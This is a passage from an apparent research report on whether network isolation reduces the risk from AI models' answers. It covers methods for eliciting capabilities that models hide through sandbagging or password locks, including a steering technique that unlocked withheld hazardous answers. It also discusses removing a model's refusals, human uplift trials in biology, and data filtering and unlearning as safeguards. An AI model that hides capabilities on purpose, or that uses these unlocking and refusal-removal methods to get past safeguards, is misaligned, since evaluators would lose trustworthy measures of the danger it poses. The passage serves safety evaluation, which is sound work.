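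*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods of bringing out hidden abilities in models. According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), both prompting and fine-tuning could do this, but only fine-tuning worked on code. Steering, which adds a fixed quantity to the model's internal activity while it runs, failed. *Activation Flow* (2026) notes that Hofstätter and colleagues recommended fine-tuning wherever possible.

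Le and colleagues then found a form of steering that does work. They write a model's internal activity at some layer as a list of numbers h, and find the direction v that separates its locked state from its unlocked one. Instead of adding to h, they set its position along v to the value t that it has when the model is unlocked:

new h = h − (h·v)v + tv

In one small model, the locked position was −28 and the unlocked one 68. Pushing the model from the first toward the second barely improved accuracy until the position passed roughly 31, after which accuracy rose sharply. Across eleven models, this method recovered between 94% and 101% of the hidden performance on multiple-choice questions without changing any weights. A direction found with school science questions also released withheld answers about hazardous subjects, so someone using the method wouldn't need hazardous examples to find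 a direction that works.

The method needs a sample of the model in its unlocked state, which real testers may not have. *Activation Flow* describes how to build a substitute from some correct answers and the locked model's activity. Both methods also require access to the model's internals. Anyone with an open-weight model's weights has that access, even on an air-gapped machine, but someone using a chat window doesn't.

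Fine-tuning did much worse in a November 2026 experiment. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) compares methods on versions of Mistral, an open-weight model. Some versions had a password lock, and others had circuit-breaking, a harder kind of lock that disrupts the model's internal activity each time it runs. "Base" and "instruct" are the model before and after its developer trained it to follow instructions. The figures are accuracy in per cent.

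| Method | Password, base | Password, instruct | Circuit-breaking, base | Circuit-breaking, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Writing the start of the answer for the model | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
| Adding random noise to the weights | 15.6 | 15.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| The paper's new method of altering the weights | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |

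On the password locks, prompting with five examples scored about 30 points higher than fine-tuning. The fine-tuning results varied widely from run to run, so details of the training probably explain part of the conflict with Greenblatt and colleagues' results. No method came first in every column. The new method was never more than about 6 points behind the best, while each of the other four was at least 13 points behind in at least one column.

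*Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) cites work that recovered almost all the performance hidden by these locks, with only a weak model to supply the examples and then grade the answers. But it also cites evidence that training on harmless, unrelated data can erase most behaviours that researchers implant in this way, so an ability that a model hides for some other reason could be harder to bring out.

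### Crossing reasoning with access

A single score mixes what a model remembers, what it works out and what it looks up. To separate them, testers can vary reasoning and tool access independently. Reasoning could be off, or on with a small, medium or large token budget. The model could have no tools, local tools only, or local tools plus the web. The same model should attempt the same tasks in all twelve combinations, and testers should put equal effort into eliciting its best performance in each.

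The web condition should include the local tools, so that comparing it with a condition that has only local tools shows what the network adds. If it were compared with a "no tools" condition, the difference would also include whatever a compiler or calculator contributed, and a sealed machine can have both. Switching off reasoning doesn't necessarily stop a model with tools from working in steps, because it can still call a tool twenty times in a row without writing anything between the calls.

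An invented example with four of the combinations shows why both factors matter.

| | Without the web | With the web | Share of the score lost without the web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | 20% | 35% | 43% |
| Reasoning on | 55% | 65% | 15% |

Isolation lowers the model's score from 35 points to 20 without reasoning, a 43% drop, and from 65 to 55 with reasoning, a 15% drop. A laboratory that tested the model with reasoning off and then let people use it with reasoning on would think isolation was nearly three times as effective as it was. Reasoning adds 35 points offline but only 30 online, because the model can answer some questions either by searching or by reasoning more.

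Small tests can't measure such differences reliably. If each score comes from 100 separate questions, the standard error of the difference between 55% and 65% is:

√(0.55 × 0.45 ÷ 100 + 0.65 × 0.35 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.069

The 95% margin of error is about twice that, or 13.5 points, which is larger than the 10-point difference. With 1,000 questions, it falls to about 4 points. Using the same questions in both conditions and comparing the results question by question usually narrows the margin further.

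The share of a score that isolation removes could replace the invented figures for *e*, the fraction of the risk from answers that isolation removes. It would be only a first approximation. If a harmful project depends on a few hard steps, losing 15% of the score could make no difference or could stop the project. Randomised trials with people come closer to measuring the effect on the project.

### Comparisons that developers have published

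OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) comes closest to a full crossed test, giving scores at three levels of reasoning, with and without tools. The table covers the larger model. AIME is a mathematics competition for American school students, and GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions. The last column is calculated from OpenAI's scores.

| Test | Reasoning | Without tools | With tools | Share of the score lost without tools |
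|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Low | 5.2% | 9.1% | 43% |
| | Medium | 8.6% | 11.3% | 24% |
| | High | 14.9% | 19.0% | 22% |
| AIME 2025 | Low | 50.4% | 72.9% | 31% |
| | Medium | 80.0% | 91.6% | 13% |
| | High | 92.5% | 97.9% | 6% |
| GPQA Diamond | Low | 67.1% | 68.1% | 1% |
| | Medium | 73.1% | 73.5% | 1% |
| | High | 80.1% | 80.9% | 1% |

On the first two tests, the model depended less on tools as it reasoned more, as in the invented example. The smaller model followed the same pattern on AIME but not on Humanity's Last Exam, where it lost 33% of its score without tools at low reasoning, 20% at medium and 37% at high. The smaller model stores fewer facts, so it may have needed to look up more, and perhaps it made good use of what it found only when it reasoned for longer, though this is a guess from three pairs of scores.

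Two parts of the design are missing. There is no score with reasoning fully off, because "low" was the lowest setting. The card also doesn't separate the web from local tools, although OpenAI had trained the models to use both a browser and Python. The last column therefore gives the cost of taking away every tool. Taking away only the network should cost no more than that, provided that local tools don't hurt. On AIME it probably costs almost nothing, because a competition problem contains everything needed for the answer and the useful tool is Python. (Local tools do sometimes hurt. With low reasoning, the smaller model's rating in competitive programming fell from 1,366 to 1,251 when it had a terminal.)

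Wallace and colleagues studied how dangerous a skilled and well-funded attacker could make the same model. They assumed the attacker could spend millions of dollars on computing, and used OpenAI's own training methods to remove the refusals and improve the model at biology and hacking. In biology, most of the improvement came from the loss of refusals and from web browsing. Voting among many answers didn't help on the two biology tests where they tried it, so web searches seem to have provided something for that material that extra computing couldn't.

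In hacking, by contrast, isolation would have removed very little of the model's ability to solve the security puzzles. The researchers trained it on these puzzles with a browser available, but it didn't try to browse 74% of the time, and browsing turned up useful information only 4% of the time. Most failures came from poor time management, clumsy use of tools and giving up too early, which browsing would not have fixed.

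That result may not extend to real attacks. The web was less useful in the study than it would be in practice, because each puzzle came with its target and the researchers blocked every site they could find that discussed the puzzles. They also ran gpt-oss only at its highest reasoning setting, so the study didn't measure how much more a model would rely on browsing if it reasoned less.

Less has been published about newer and stronger models. *Section 6*, part of an unofficial summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives two comparisons. On Humanity's Last Exam, the model scored 64.7% with tools and 56.8% without them, a relative drop of 12%. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, it scored 86.9% with tools and 24.0% with neither tools nor reasoning, a relative drop of 72%.

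The BrowseComp figures can't show what isolation alone would do, because reasoning and tools changed together and the summary gives no score for reasoning without tools. The Humanity's Last Exam comparison has no score with reasoning off or with only local tools. Its tools condition also included code execution and a budget of up to 3 million tokens, according to the summary's *Humanity's Last Exam* page, so some of the 7.9-point difference may have come from offline computing.

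Even so, the losses range from about 1% on graduate science questions to 72% on a test designed around web searches, and they vary much more between tests than between any two models on the same test. A single percentage for the effect of isolation would mean very little without the task it was measured on.

### Leaked answers, blocked pages and missing equipment

Errors in such tests can make isolation look more or less effective than it is. If a model saw the test answers in training, its offline score will be too high. Suppose 10 of the 55 offline points in the invented example came from memorised answers that the model would otherwise have had to look up. On fresh questions it would score 45% offline and still 65% online, so isolation would remove 31% of the score instead of 15%. According to *Section 6*, the 24.0% score on BrowseComp without tools or reasoning suggests that some answers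 had leaked into the training data. *Overview*, from the same summary, adds that Anthropic dropped one image benchmark because it could not resolve the contamination.

A model tested with internet access may find the answers online. Wallace and colleagues had another model search for sites with solutions to their hacking puzzles, then blocked those sites and nearly any page that contained a puzzle's name or answer. For Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic blocked known sources, had a model read every transcript, and marked an answer as wrong if the model had looked it up. These checks can miss cases. Anthropic (2026) lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score on that test from 53.1% to 53.0% after a better method found three more cases.

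Blocking sites can also distort the results. When OpenAI tested models on finding mistakes in published laboratory methods, it blocked a site where scientists share such methods, because the original versions would have given the answers away. The test needed this block to be fair, but a scientist with a faulty method would look on that kind of site. The online score therefore understates how much a connection would help her, which makes isolation look less effective than it would be.

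A token limit can bias the comparison in the opposite direction. An offline model may use a million tokens to work out what a connected one finds in a single search. If both have the same limit, the offline model fails on the longest tasks, and the testers conclude that it needed the web when it only needed more tokens. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores across a range of budgets. For an isolated system, it would be useful to know how large a budget the offline model needs to match the connected one, if it ever does.

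The test machine may also lack tools or materials that a real user would have. Wallace and colleagues gave their model simple scaffolding and basic tools, and acknowledge that specialised security software, help from other models or a scaffold that divides the work among several agents might have raised its scores. A model may also score low in the "local tools" condition because the disk is nearly empty. Mythos Preview, for instance, had the cipher's code, a test program and three papers when it found its attack on seven-round AES. Testers should therefore stock the machine with whatever the eventual users could bring in, including a technical library if the rules allow one.

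### Setting a safety margin

Since no test can show that the elicitation gap is zero, evaluators can leave room for it. Davidson and colleagues proposed a "safety buffer", meaning that a developer brings in protective measures at a level of capability below the one it considers dangerous. They didn't say how many points it should be on any given test. One way to set it is:

action level = danger level − allowance for elicitation − allowance for chance

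In another invented case, experts decide that a model that scores 70% on some test would give real help to a person planning harm. The laboratory has retested four older models, with unchanged weights, six months after their first tests, and better techniques raised their scores by 4, 6, 9 and 15 points. A cautious laboratory would allow for the largest gain, 15 points. With 400 questions and a score near 50%, the standard error is 2.5 points, so a one-sided 95% allowance is about 4 points. The action level is then 70 − 15 − 4, or 51%.

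The allowance for elicitation is the hardest part to justify. The two software scores for Claude Sonnet 3.5 are 29 points apart, whereas the extra methods that Wallace and colleagues tried on gpt-oss for hacking never added more than 4 points. A 15-point margin would have been far too small for the first and needlessly strict for the second. A testing team can check its skill on password-locked models. If a model scores 60% with the password and the team can get only 48% without it, the team has missed 12 points. The lock may be easier to overcome than a natural gap, so the team should probably allow at least 12 points.

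The right margin also depends on who will use the model. AISI notes that malicious actors may differ widely in technical skill, expert knowledge and access to computing. Someone who can only type questions into an isolated machine can't fine-tune the model. The operators can also retest it every few months and tighten the rules. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can fine-tune them and the developer can't take them back, so the margin has to cover improvements that other people make over years.

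The model in the crossed example scores 65% online and 55% offline. Both scores are above the action level of 51%, so the model would still need other safeguards if disconnected. A laboratory that ignored the margin might treat isolation as enough, because the offline score is 15 points below the danger level of 70%. But an improvement as large as the biggest in the laboratory's own retests would raise the offline score to that level.

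## What stands between an answer and harm

Even a perfect score on such a test measures only a model's answers. The last premise in the argument against relying on isolation is that a delivered answer can lead to harm. People who think the worry is overstated usually dispute this premise. They point out that a weapon is a physical object, and that a model that only writes text leaves nearly all the work of making one to its reader. If they are right, isolation still doesn't prevent dangerous answers, but those answers are much less risky than the argument suggests.

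### Knowledge that protocols leave out

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons programmes at George Mason University, argued in her 2014 book *Barriers to Bioweapons* that the main obstacle to developing such weapons is tacit knowledge, the skills and know-how that people can't fully put into words. Her *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* applies the same argument to AI.

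Her main example is a Soviet biological weapon that an institute in Russia designed and sent to a plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, for production. The plant received samples and extensive written protocols, but its staff could not make the weapon until some of the designers came to work alongside them. Adapting the process to the plant took another three years of experiments. The whole effort lasted five years, and the result differed from the original design.

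Some of the missing knowledge belongs to individuals, who may not realise that how they do something matters. Some belongs to a team and tends to disappear when the team splits up. Written instructions are also based on one laboratory's water, equipment and staff, and need changing to work in another. A weapons project has many stages that need different skills, and a failure at any stage can spoil the earlier work. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley adds that a beginner can't tell when a model's advice is wrong, and that even perfect advice is only more written instruction.

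The Soviet case is strong evidence that a document isn't enough, since even professionals who had samples failed. It is weaker evidence about a model, which users can question about a failed batch, unlike the protocols at Stepnogorsk. The visiting designers could answer questions and demonstrate techniques, and nobody knows how much of their help would have worked in writing. The plant was also producing a weapon for a superpower's army, which is harder than many things a smaller group might attempt.

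### When calculation can't replace a measurement

A sufficiently capable model might try to calculate what will happen instead of relying on the trial and error, but in chemistry an exact calculation is often infeasible. Storing the exact quantum state of 28 electrons, using a grid with ten points in each of the three directions, would take 10^(3 × 28), or 10⁸⁴, numbers, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

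Scientists use approximations instead, but the computing time for the more accurate ones rises steeply with the number of electrons. If it grows with the fourth power, a calculation that takes 100 minutes for 100 electrons takes nearly two years for 1,000. The answer may still be off by several per cent. It also describes an ideal material, whereas a real sample has impurities that only a measurement can reveal.

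A plan does not have to be exact if its user can test it and try again. But testing takes time and money, and it gives others a chance to notice. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes several cases in which the mere prospect of an inspection or police activity led a secret programme to halt work, move equipment or destroy material.

### How much of the work an answer finishes

The objection is much more persuasive about biology and chemistry than about software. Its strength depends on how much remains to be done after the model has answered and how easily the user can check the answer.

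| Field | What the answer can be | What remains for the user | How the user can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | A working program | Reaching a system that still has the flaw | Run it on a copy of the target |
| Cryptography | A complete method of attack | Getting enough data and computing power | Run it, or have experts study the proof |
| Biology and chemistry | A plan, and advice when it fails | Materials, equipment, manual skill and repeated experiments | Laboratory work |
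| Persuasion | The finished message | Reaching readers | Watch how people react |

In software, the text of an answer can be almost everything an attacker needs. An exploit that works on a sealed machine will work on any other machine with the same flaw and similar defences, and it is easy to copy. The attacker still has to find such a machine and get access to it. Cryptography is similar, but an attack can be correct and still useless. The one on seven-round AES, for example, needs more data than anyone could collect.

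Persuasion needs no equipment, because reading a message can be enough to change someone's mind. The first person to read an isolated model's output is the user or a member of staff, which is why gatekeepers were such a concern in the literature on AI boxing. A user who wants to persuade other people can take a speech or a set of leaflets written by the model outside the barrier, and the text will be just as persuasive there. Isolation does prevent the model from holding thousands of conversations at once and adjusting each to the person's replies.

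Text does no harm until someone uses it, so estimates of the risk from an answer should be reduced, but not by the same amount in all four fields. The reduction should be small for a working exploit and large for a laboratory plan. Experiments with people give some idea of how large it should be.

### Trials of written plans

Researchers measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with a model than with the resources they would otherwise have. Most of the trials below gave the comparison group internet access, so they measured what the model adds to public sources. If the comparison group had no help at all, the difference would also include everything a search engine would have supplied. An early classroom exercise, from 2023, had no comparison group, so it could show that chatbots gave students worrying information but not that the students needed a chatbot to get it.

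The first sizeable trials, in 2024, found little sign that language models helped. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports a trial in which RAND, an American research institute, assigned 15 small teams to plan a biological attack with either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. Access to a model made no statistically significant difference to how workable experts thought the plans were (p = 0.64). With only 15 teams, however, the trial could have detected only a very large effect. The models also dated from the summer of 2023, and some teams struggled with the models' refusals to answer.

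OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial of 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students. Everyone had the internet, and half of each group also had GPT-4. Participants wrote answers to five tasks, and graders who did not know who had used the model scored the answers out of 10. GPT-4 raised accuracy by an average of 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students, but neither gain was statistically significant. The experts' version of GPT-4 did not refuse requests, which may explain part of the difference between the groups.

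GPT-4 had no web browser or other tools in this trial, so whatever it contributed came from its weights and would have been the same behind an air gap. The participants' search histories also showed that dangerous information was easier to find online than OpenAI's researchers had expected. The trial supports the sceptics in two ways, since the model added little and information was not what people lacked.

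In later planning trials, models helped more. In one that Anthropic ran in 2025, novices with a model wrote somewhat better plans than novices without one, but even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. In another, biologists with PhDs who used Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high on a written virology task as those who used only the internet. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, experts with the model averaged 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1, and those with only the internet averaged 0.37. Graders did not consider even the best plans fully workable.

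The largest planning trial comes from Amazon. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, recruited 527 non-experts, most of whom had taken at least one relevant college course, and gave them fictional scenarios involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons (CBRN). Unlike the 2024 trials, this one used the model in place of ordinary search. It had three groups in each field:

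- One group planned with a search engine and stopped.
- Another planned with an unreleased Amazon model and stopped.
- The last planned with a search engine on the first day, then revised the plan with the model on the second.

This let the researchers separate help in writing a plan from help in improving one. Experts scored the plans without knowing which group had written them. An improvement counted as "material" only if it was statistically significant after a correction for the number of measures, equaled at least 10% of the scale, and appeared in both the new plans and the revised ones.

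Only the radiological plans met that standard, and the biological ones showed the least uplift. Amazon then changed the model's training and content filter, and a repeat test found no material uplift. The standard is hard to meet with about 45 people in each group, so the model could still have had a moderate effect in fields that didn't meet it.

Experts rated 69% of the model-assisted chemical plans as containing expert-quality instruction, yet the model produced no material uplift in chemistry. Good instructions evidently don't guarantee a better plan than a search engine would have given. Gupta and colleagues also stress that nobody carried out any of the plans, so the scores are experts' guesses about what would happen.

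### From the screen to the laboratory bench

People gain much more from language models on tasks they can finish on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Four of the sets had expert scores, and the assisted novices beat the experts on three of them.

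The models working alone often did better than the novices who were using them. People asked poor questions or failed to use good answers, so users sometimes limited the results even on tasks that involved no physical work. People using a model isolated from the network would presumably have the same problems.

The best evidence on laboratory work comes from the non-profit Active Site. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked in a real laboratory on five tasks that together resembled the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Half, chosen at random, had the internet, including YouTube. The other half also had the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters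 that normally block dangerous biology. Nobody taught either group the techniques or told them which of the supplied materials to use.

The main measure was completion of three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). This surprised anyone who had expected high scores on virology tests to translate into laboratory skill. OpenAI's o3 had already beaten 94% of expert virologists on a written test of troubleshooting experiments (METR, 2026).

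With only nine successes, however, the trial could not settle much. The confidence interval for the ratio of success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with the model cutting success by three-quarters or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

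The more detailed measures suggest a modest benefit. People with language models did better at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. On one task, keeping human cells alive and growing, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others. The researchers pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to a language model makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison. A much smaller trial at Los Alamos, in which ten employees with no laboratory experience tried a standard biology exercise, also found a slight benefit that could have been chance.

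The results give some support to both sides of the argument about tacit knowledge. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which fits the idea that people learn manual skills by watching. Those with models also became less convinced over time that the models helped. But more than half of the people without a model taught themselves to keep cells alive, which the researchers had expected to depend on unwritten skill.

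### Bad hands or bad advice

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examines the participants' conversations and notebooks to find out whether they failed because text can't teach manual skill or because the models gave them bad advice. Newer models could change the result a great deal if bad advice was the cause, but may not change it much if the cause was the limits of text.

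They concentrated on one task, which began with choosing which pieces of DNA to combine. This part needs no manual skill, because the answer follows from sequences that the participants already had. The original analysis had recorded 56 people with models as asking for the right materials, and only 12 of them went on to succeed, which suggested that most had failed at the bench. But many of the 56 had asked for wrong pieces along with the right ones. Their notebooks gave a different picture:

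| Stage | People with models |
|---|---|
| Began the trial | 77 |
| Asked for materials | 60 |
| Used the right pieces | 33 |
| Also used the right method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Of the 60 people who asked for materials, 31 chose the wrong materials or method and could not have succeeded, however skilled they were. Of the 29 who chose correctly, 12 (41%) succeeded and 17 failed, so the manual work was also an obstacle. The true success rate for the manual work could be lower than 41%, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful workers.

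Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. They expect a repeat of the trial to show more uplift. The step that stopped so many people required an answer that a better model could work out from the sequences alone, without a network connection.

### Weeks to learn, or years

In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, SecureBio's Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) also challenge the idea that tacit knowledge is a single high barrier. They rank the skills by how long they take to learn. Simple manual techniques take days with a supervisor and weeks without one. Following a whole procedure in order and recognising common failures take weeks or months. Adjusting a procedure to local conditions can take years, as can diagnosing a failure that nobody has documented.

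They argue that basic skills are common, since American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related subjects in 2022, and that some routes to harm would need little more. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would reply that a weapon also needs skills that are slow to learn and an organisation that can combine them. Much of their disagreement is about what a harmful project requires. The trials can't resolve that, because Active Site supplied the laboratory, equipment and materials and didn't ask participants to combine the tasks into one project.

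A model is likely to be most useful in the middle of the scale. It can't supply manual skill, but troubleshooting is largely describing what went wrong and deciding what to try next, and the best models now outscore most experts on written tests of this. A model can therefore give the user some of a mentor's advice as text. It is still uncertain how much, because the tests provide a clear description of the failure, while a beginner may not notice the detail that matters.

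### People who already have the skills

Most of the large trials studied novices, who are easy to recruit and numerous. They may be the wrong people to worry about. Suppose a project succeeds only if its plan is sound and someone can carry it out:

chance of success = chance of a sound plan × chance of carrying it out

In an invented example, a model raises the chance of a sound plan from 20% to 80%. A novice has a 5% chance of carrying it out, and a trained person has a 50% chance.

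| User | Without the model | With the model | Added chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 1% | 4% | 3 points |
| Trained person | 10% | 40% | 30 points |

The model quadruples both chances, but it adds ten times as much for the trained person. A trial with novices would need about a thousand participants to detect the change reliably, while one with trained people might need fewer than a hundred. The example also exposes a weakness in the claim that physical obstacles make a model harmless. They keep the novice's chance low, but they don't stop the model from multiplying it. (The formula treats the two chances as independent. If the only people who can carry out a plan are those who could have written it themselves, the model adds much less.)

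Real trained people will gain less than this if they already plan well. The evidence so far comes mostly from written tasks. In OpenAI's 2024 trial, the experts gained more from the model than the students did, and Anthropic's later trials found large gains for people with PhDs. Nobody seems to have published a randomised laboratory trial with trained biologists. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that GPT-5 proposed changes that made a common laboratory procedure 79 times as efficient. This was one procedure, with no comparison group of scientists working without the model, so it shows that large gains are possible but not how often they occur.

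Trained scientists have already used AI in worrying ways. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, discusses five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September, in which scientists used Claude for biological research that the company considered risky enough to block. These cases can't establish how much the model helped the scientists or what they intended.

Even a large improvement in laboratory skill might not raise the overall danger by the same factor. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that an outbreak caused by people would be twice as likely if a future repeat of the Active Site trial found that models made novices five times as successful. The smaller increase makes sense if most of the risk comes from accidents, skilled groups or states, none of which depends much on what novices can do.

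### Hiring the missing hands

A user may not need laboratory skill, because companies already make biological materials to order and run experiments for customers. Some laboratories also let customers send instructions over the internet for machines to carry out. Kathleen Vogel, who studies biological threat assessments, notes that others have identified these "cloud laboratories" as a possible future way to produce biological weapons remotely.

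*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, describes systems built on language models that have planned and carried out physical experiments. As such work becomes more standardised, less of it has to be done by hand. However, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* finds that, for now, uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for laboratory work.

Hiring a service to do the work brings other obstacles. A supplier can ask who the customer is, refuse a suspicious order and keep records that investigators can use later. Machines also do only what their instructions specify, so a customer who can't judge a result may pay for the same failure repeatedly.

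Network isolation makes a difference because a person has to carry each set of instructions out and each set of results back in, whereas a connected model could place an order, read the results and send revised instructions by itself. That person might notice what the work is for and refuse to continue. But if she wants the harmful result, isolation delays her only by the time it takes to carry the data, perhaps an hour for an experiment that lasts a week.

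## Controls on knowledge, computing and answers

Network isolation does little to make a model's answers less dangerous, so other measures are needed. A developer can limit what the model knows, an operator can limit how much it computes, and either can check its answers or choose who receives them. Some work better behind an air gap, while others depend on a connection that the air gap removes.

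### Leaving hazardous facts out of training

Data filtering removes documents on a dangerous subject before a model trains on them. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested it by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens. They wanted models that lacked knowledge related to biological threats but were otherwise normal. The filter worked like this:

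1. A language model drew up a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject.
2. A simple program searched the training data and kept every document that contained fewer than two of those terms. More than 90% of the documents passed.
3. The strictest filter deleted the rest, which came to 8.4% of the documents in the main part of training and 9.4% in a shorter final part. In the final part, a milder filter had a small classifier read the flagged documents and keep those that looked harmless.

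Filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training, and the filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests. The researchers measured hazardous knowledge with the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, but found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. They therefore added a version in which the model could not compare the options. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance.

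The filtered models also resisted relearning the missing knowledge during 10,000 steps (updates to the weights) of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. That was more than ten times as much training as earlier safeguards had withstood. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this is not much training in absolute terms, and think that good training material may be harder to get than computing power. The proxy questions and their documents cost more than $200,000 to produce.

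In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) dispute that the missing information explains this resistance. In their tests on the same models, the filtered model's advantage could disappear. Their criticism doesn't affect the other result, that the filtered models knew much less when they were released. That result matters more for a sealed machine whose users can only type questions, because they can't retrain the model.

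Filters also delete a lot of harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of hazardous documents, but only 44% of what it flagged was hazardous. Filtering by whole document can also miss short hazardous passages, and a model can learn from a few sentences. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) notes that GPT-2 was trained on English documents but picked up some basic French from short quotations in them.

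Rathi and Radford instead filtered individual tokens. As a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, they tried to remove medicine while keeping biology. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. Filtering whole documents had a much smaller effect, equivalent to cutting the computing to about one-thirtieth. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as the models grew.

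This trend is encouraging, but it comes from comparing each filtered model with an unfiltered one of the same size. A larger filtered model can still know more about the forbidden subject than a smaller one. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) reports this result in similar experiments. A developer therefore can't assume that filtering will keep models below a fixed level of danger as they grow.

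### Confining knowledge to a removable part

Filtering removes hazardous knowledge for every user, including laboratories that develop vaccines. Developers could train a separate model for each kind of customer, but this would be very expensive. Several groups have instead tried to confine the hazardous knowledge to one part of the model, which the developer can delete for some users and keep for others.

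Shilov and colleagues trained a model of 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, treating biology as the forbidden subject. Biology articles could change only a small, reserved part of the network, and the model trained on other labelled articles with that part switched off. After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero. Restoring the model's knowledge of biology then took 350 steps of retraining, the same as for a model trained on strictly filtered data. A model that had learned biology and then gone through a standard unlearning procedure needed only 50 steps to relearn it.

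Roland and colleagues extended the idea to several subjects at once. Their method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), adds a small module for each subject to every layer of the network. When the model trains on virology text, the virology module always learns from it, but the rest of the network does so only sometimes. Each module can be on or off, so one training run with four modules (virology, cyber-security, nuclear physics and a niche programming language) gives 16 possible models.

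Researchers compared GRAM with filtering in models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Deleting a module removed about as much knowledge as filtering did, and worked better when labels were missing. With half the training data unlabelled, the model without its modules predicted text on the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model did 60% of the way through training. The filtered model did as well as an ordinary model 85% of the way through, because the filter let unlabelled hazardous text through. In GRAM, much of what the model learned from such text seems to have ended up in the right module despite the missing labels.

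GRAM has to be part of training from the start, but *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for existing models of a common type called a mixture of experts. These models contain many small sub-networks, or experts, and use only a few of them for each token. The method adds new experts, trains them on hazardous text, and gives the original experts only general text, so that their hazardous knowledge fades. The developer then deletes the new experts. *Safin-1.5* (2026) describes keeping both versions, a full model for authorised users and a public one without the extra experts.

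Jin and colleagues cut Qwen3.5's score on hazardous biology questions from 83.2% to 32.4%. After 250 million tokens of ordinary further training, the score rose to 42.8%, while the score for the best of the unlearning methods they compared rose from 44.1% to 78.3%. But their own method keeps the extra experts attached during this further training and removes them afterwards, so the comparison is better evidence about a developer's own updates than about an outsider retraining the released model.

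Developers have not disclosed using any of these methods in frontier models. Anthropic, which collaborated on GRAM, has not used it in any Claude model and is not sure it ever will. GRAM's evaluation mostly measures how well a model predicts text, not whether it can help someone carry out a task. Some knowledge may also be impossible to separate. A hacking module, for example, would have to contain what helps an attacker but not what an ordinary programmer needs, and the two may largely overlap.

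### What unlearning leaves behind

Unlearning is an attempt to remove knowledge from a trained model, usually by adjusting its weights until it does badly on the forbidden subject. It costs far less than training a new model, which makes it attractive to developers who discover a problem after training.

Unlearning often hides knowledge instead of removing it. Shilov and colleagues restored the knowledge with 50 steps of fine-tuning, and Jin and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on unrelated data brought it back. A customer might therefore undo the safeguard by accident while adapting the model to its own documents. O'Brien and colleagues, citing a 2024 critique by Cooper and colleagues, say unlearning has conceptual and practical problems as well as technical ones.

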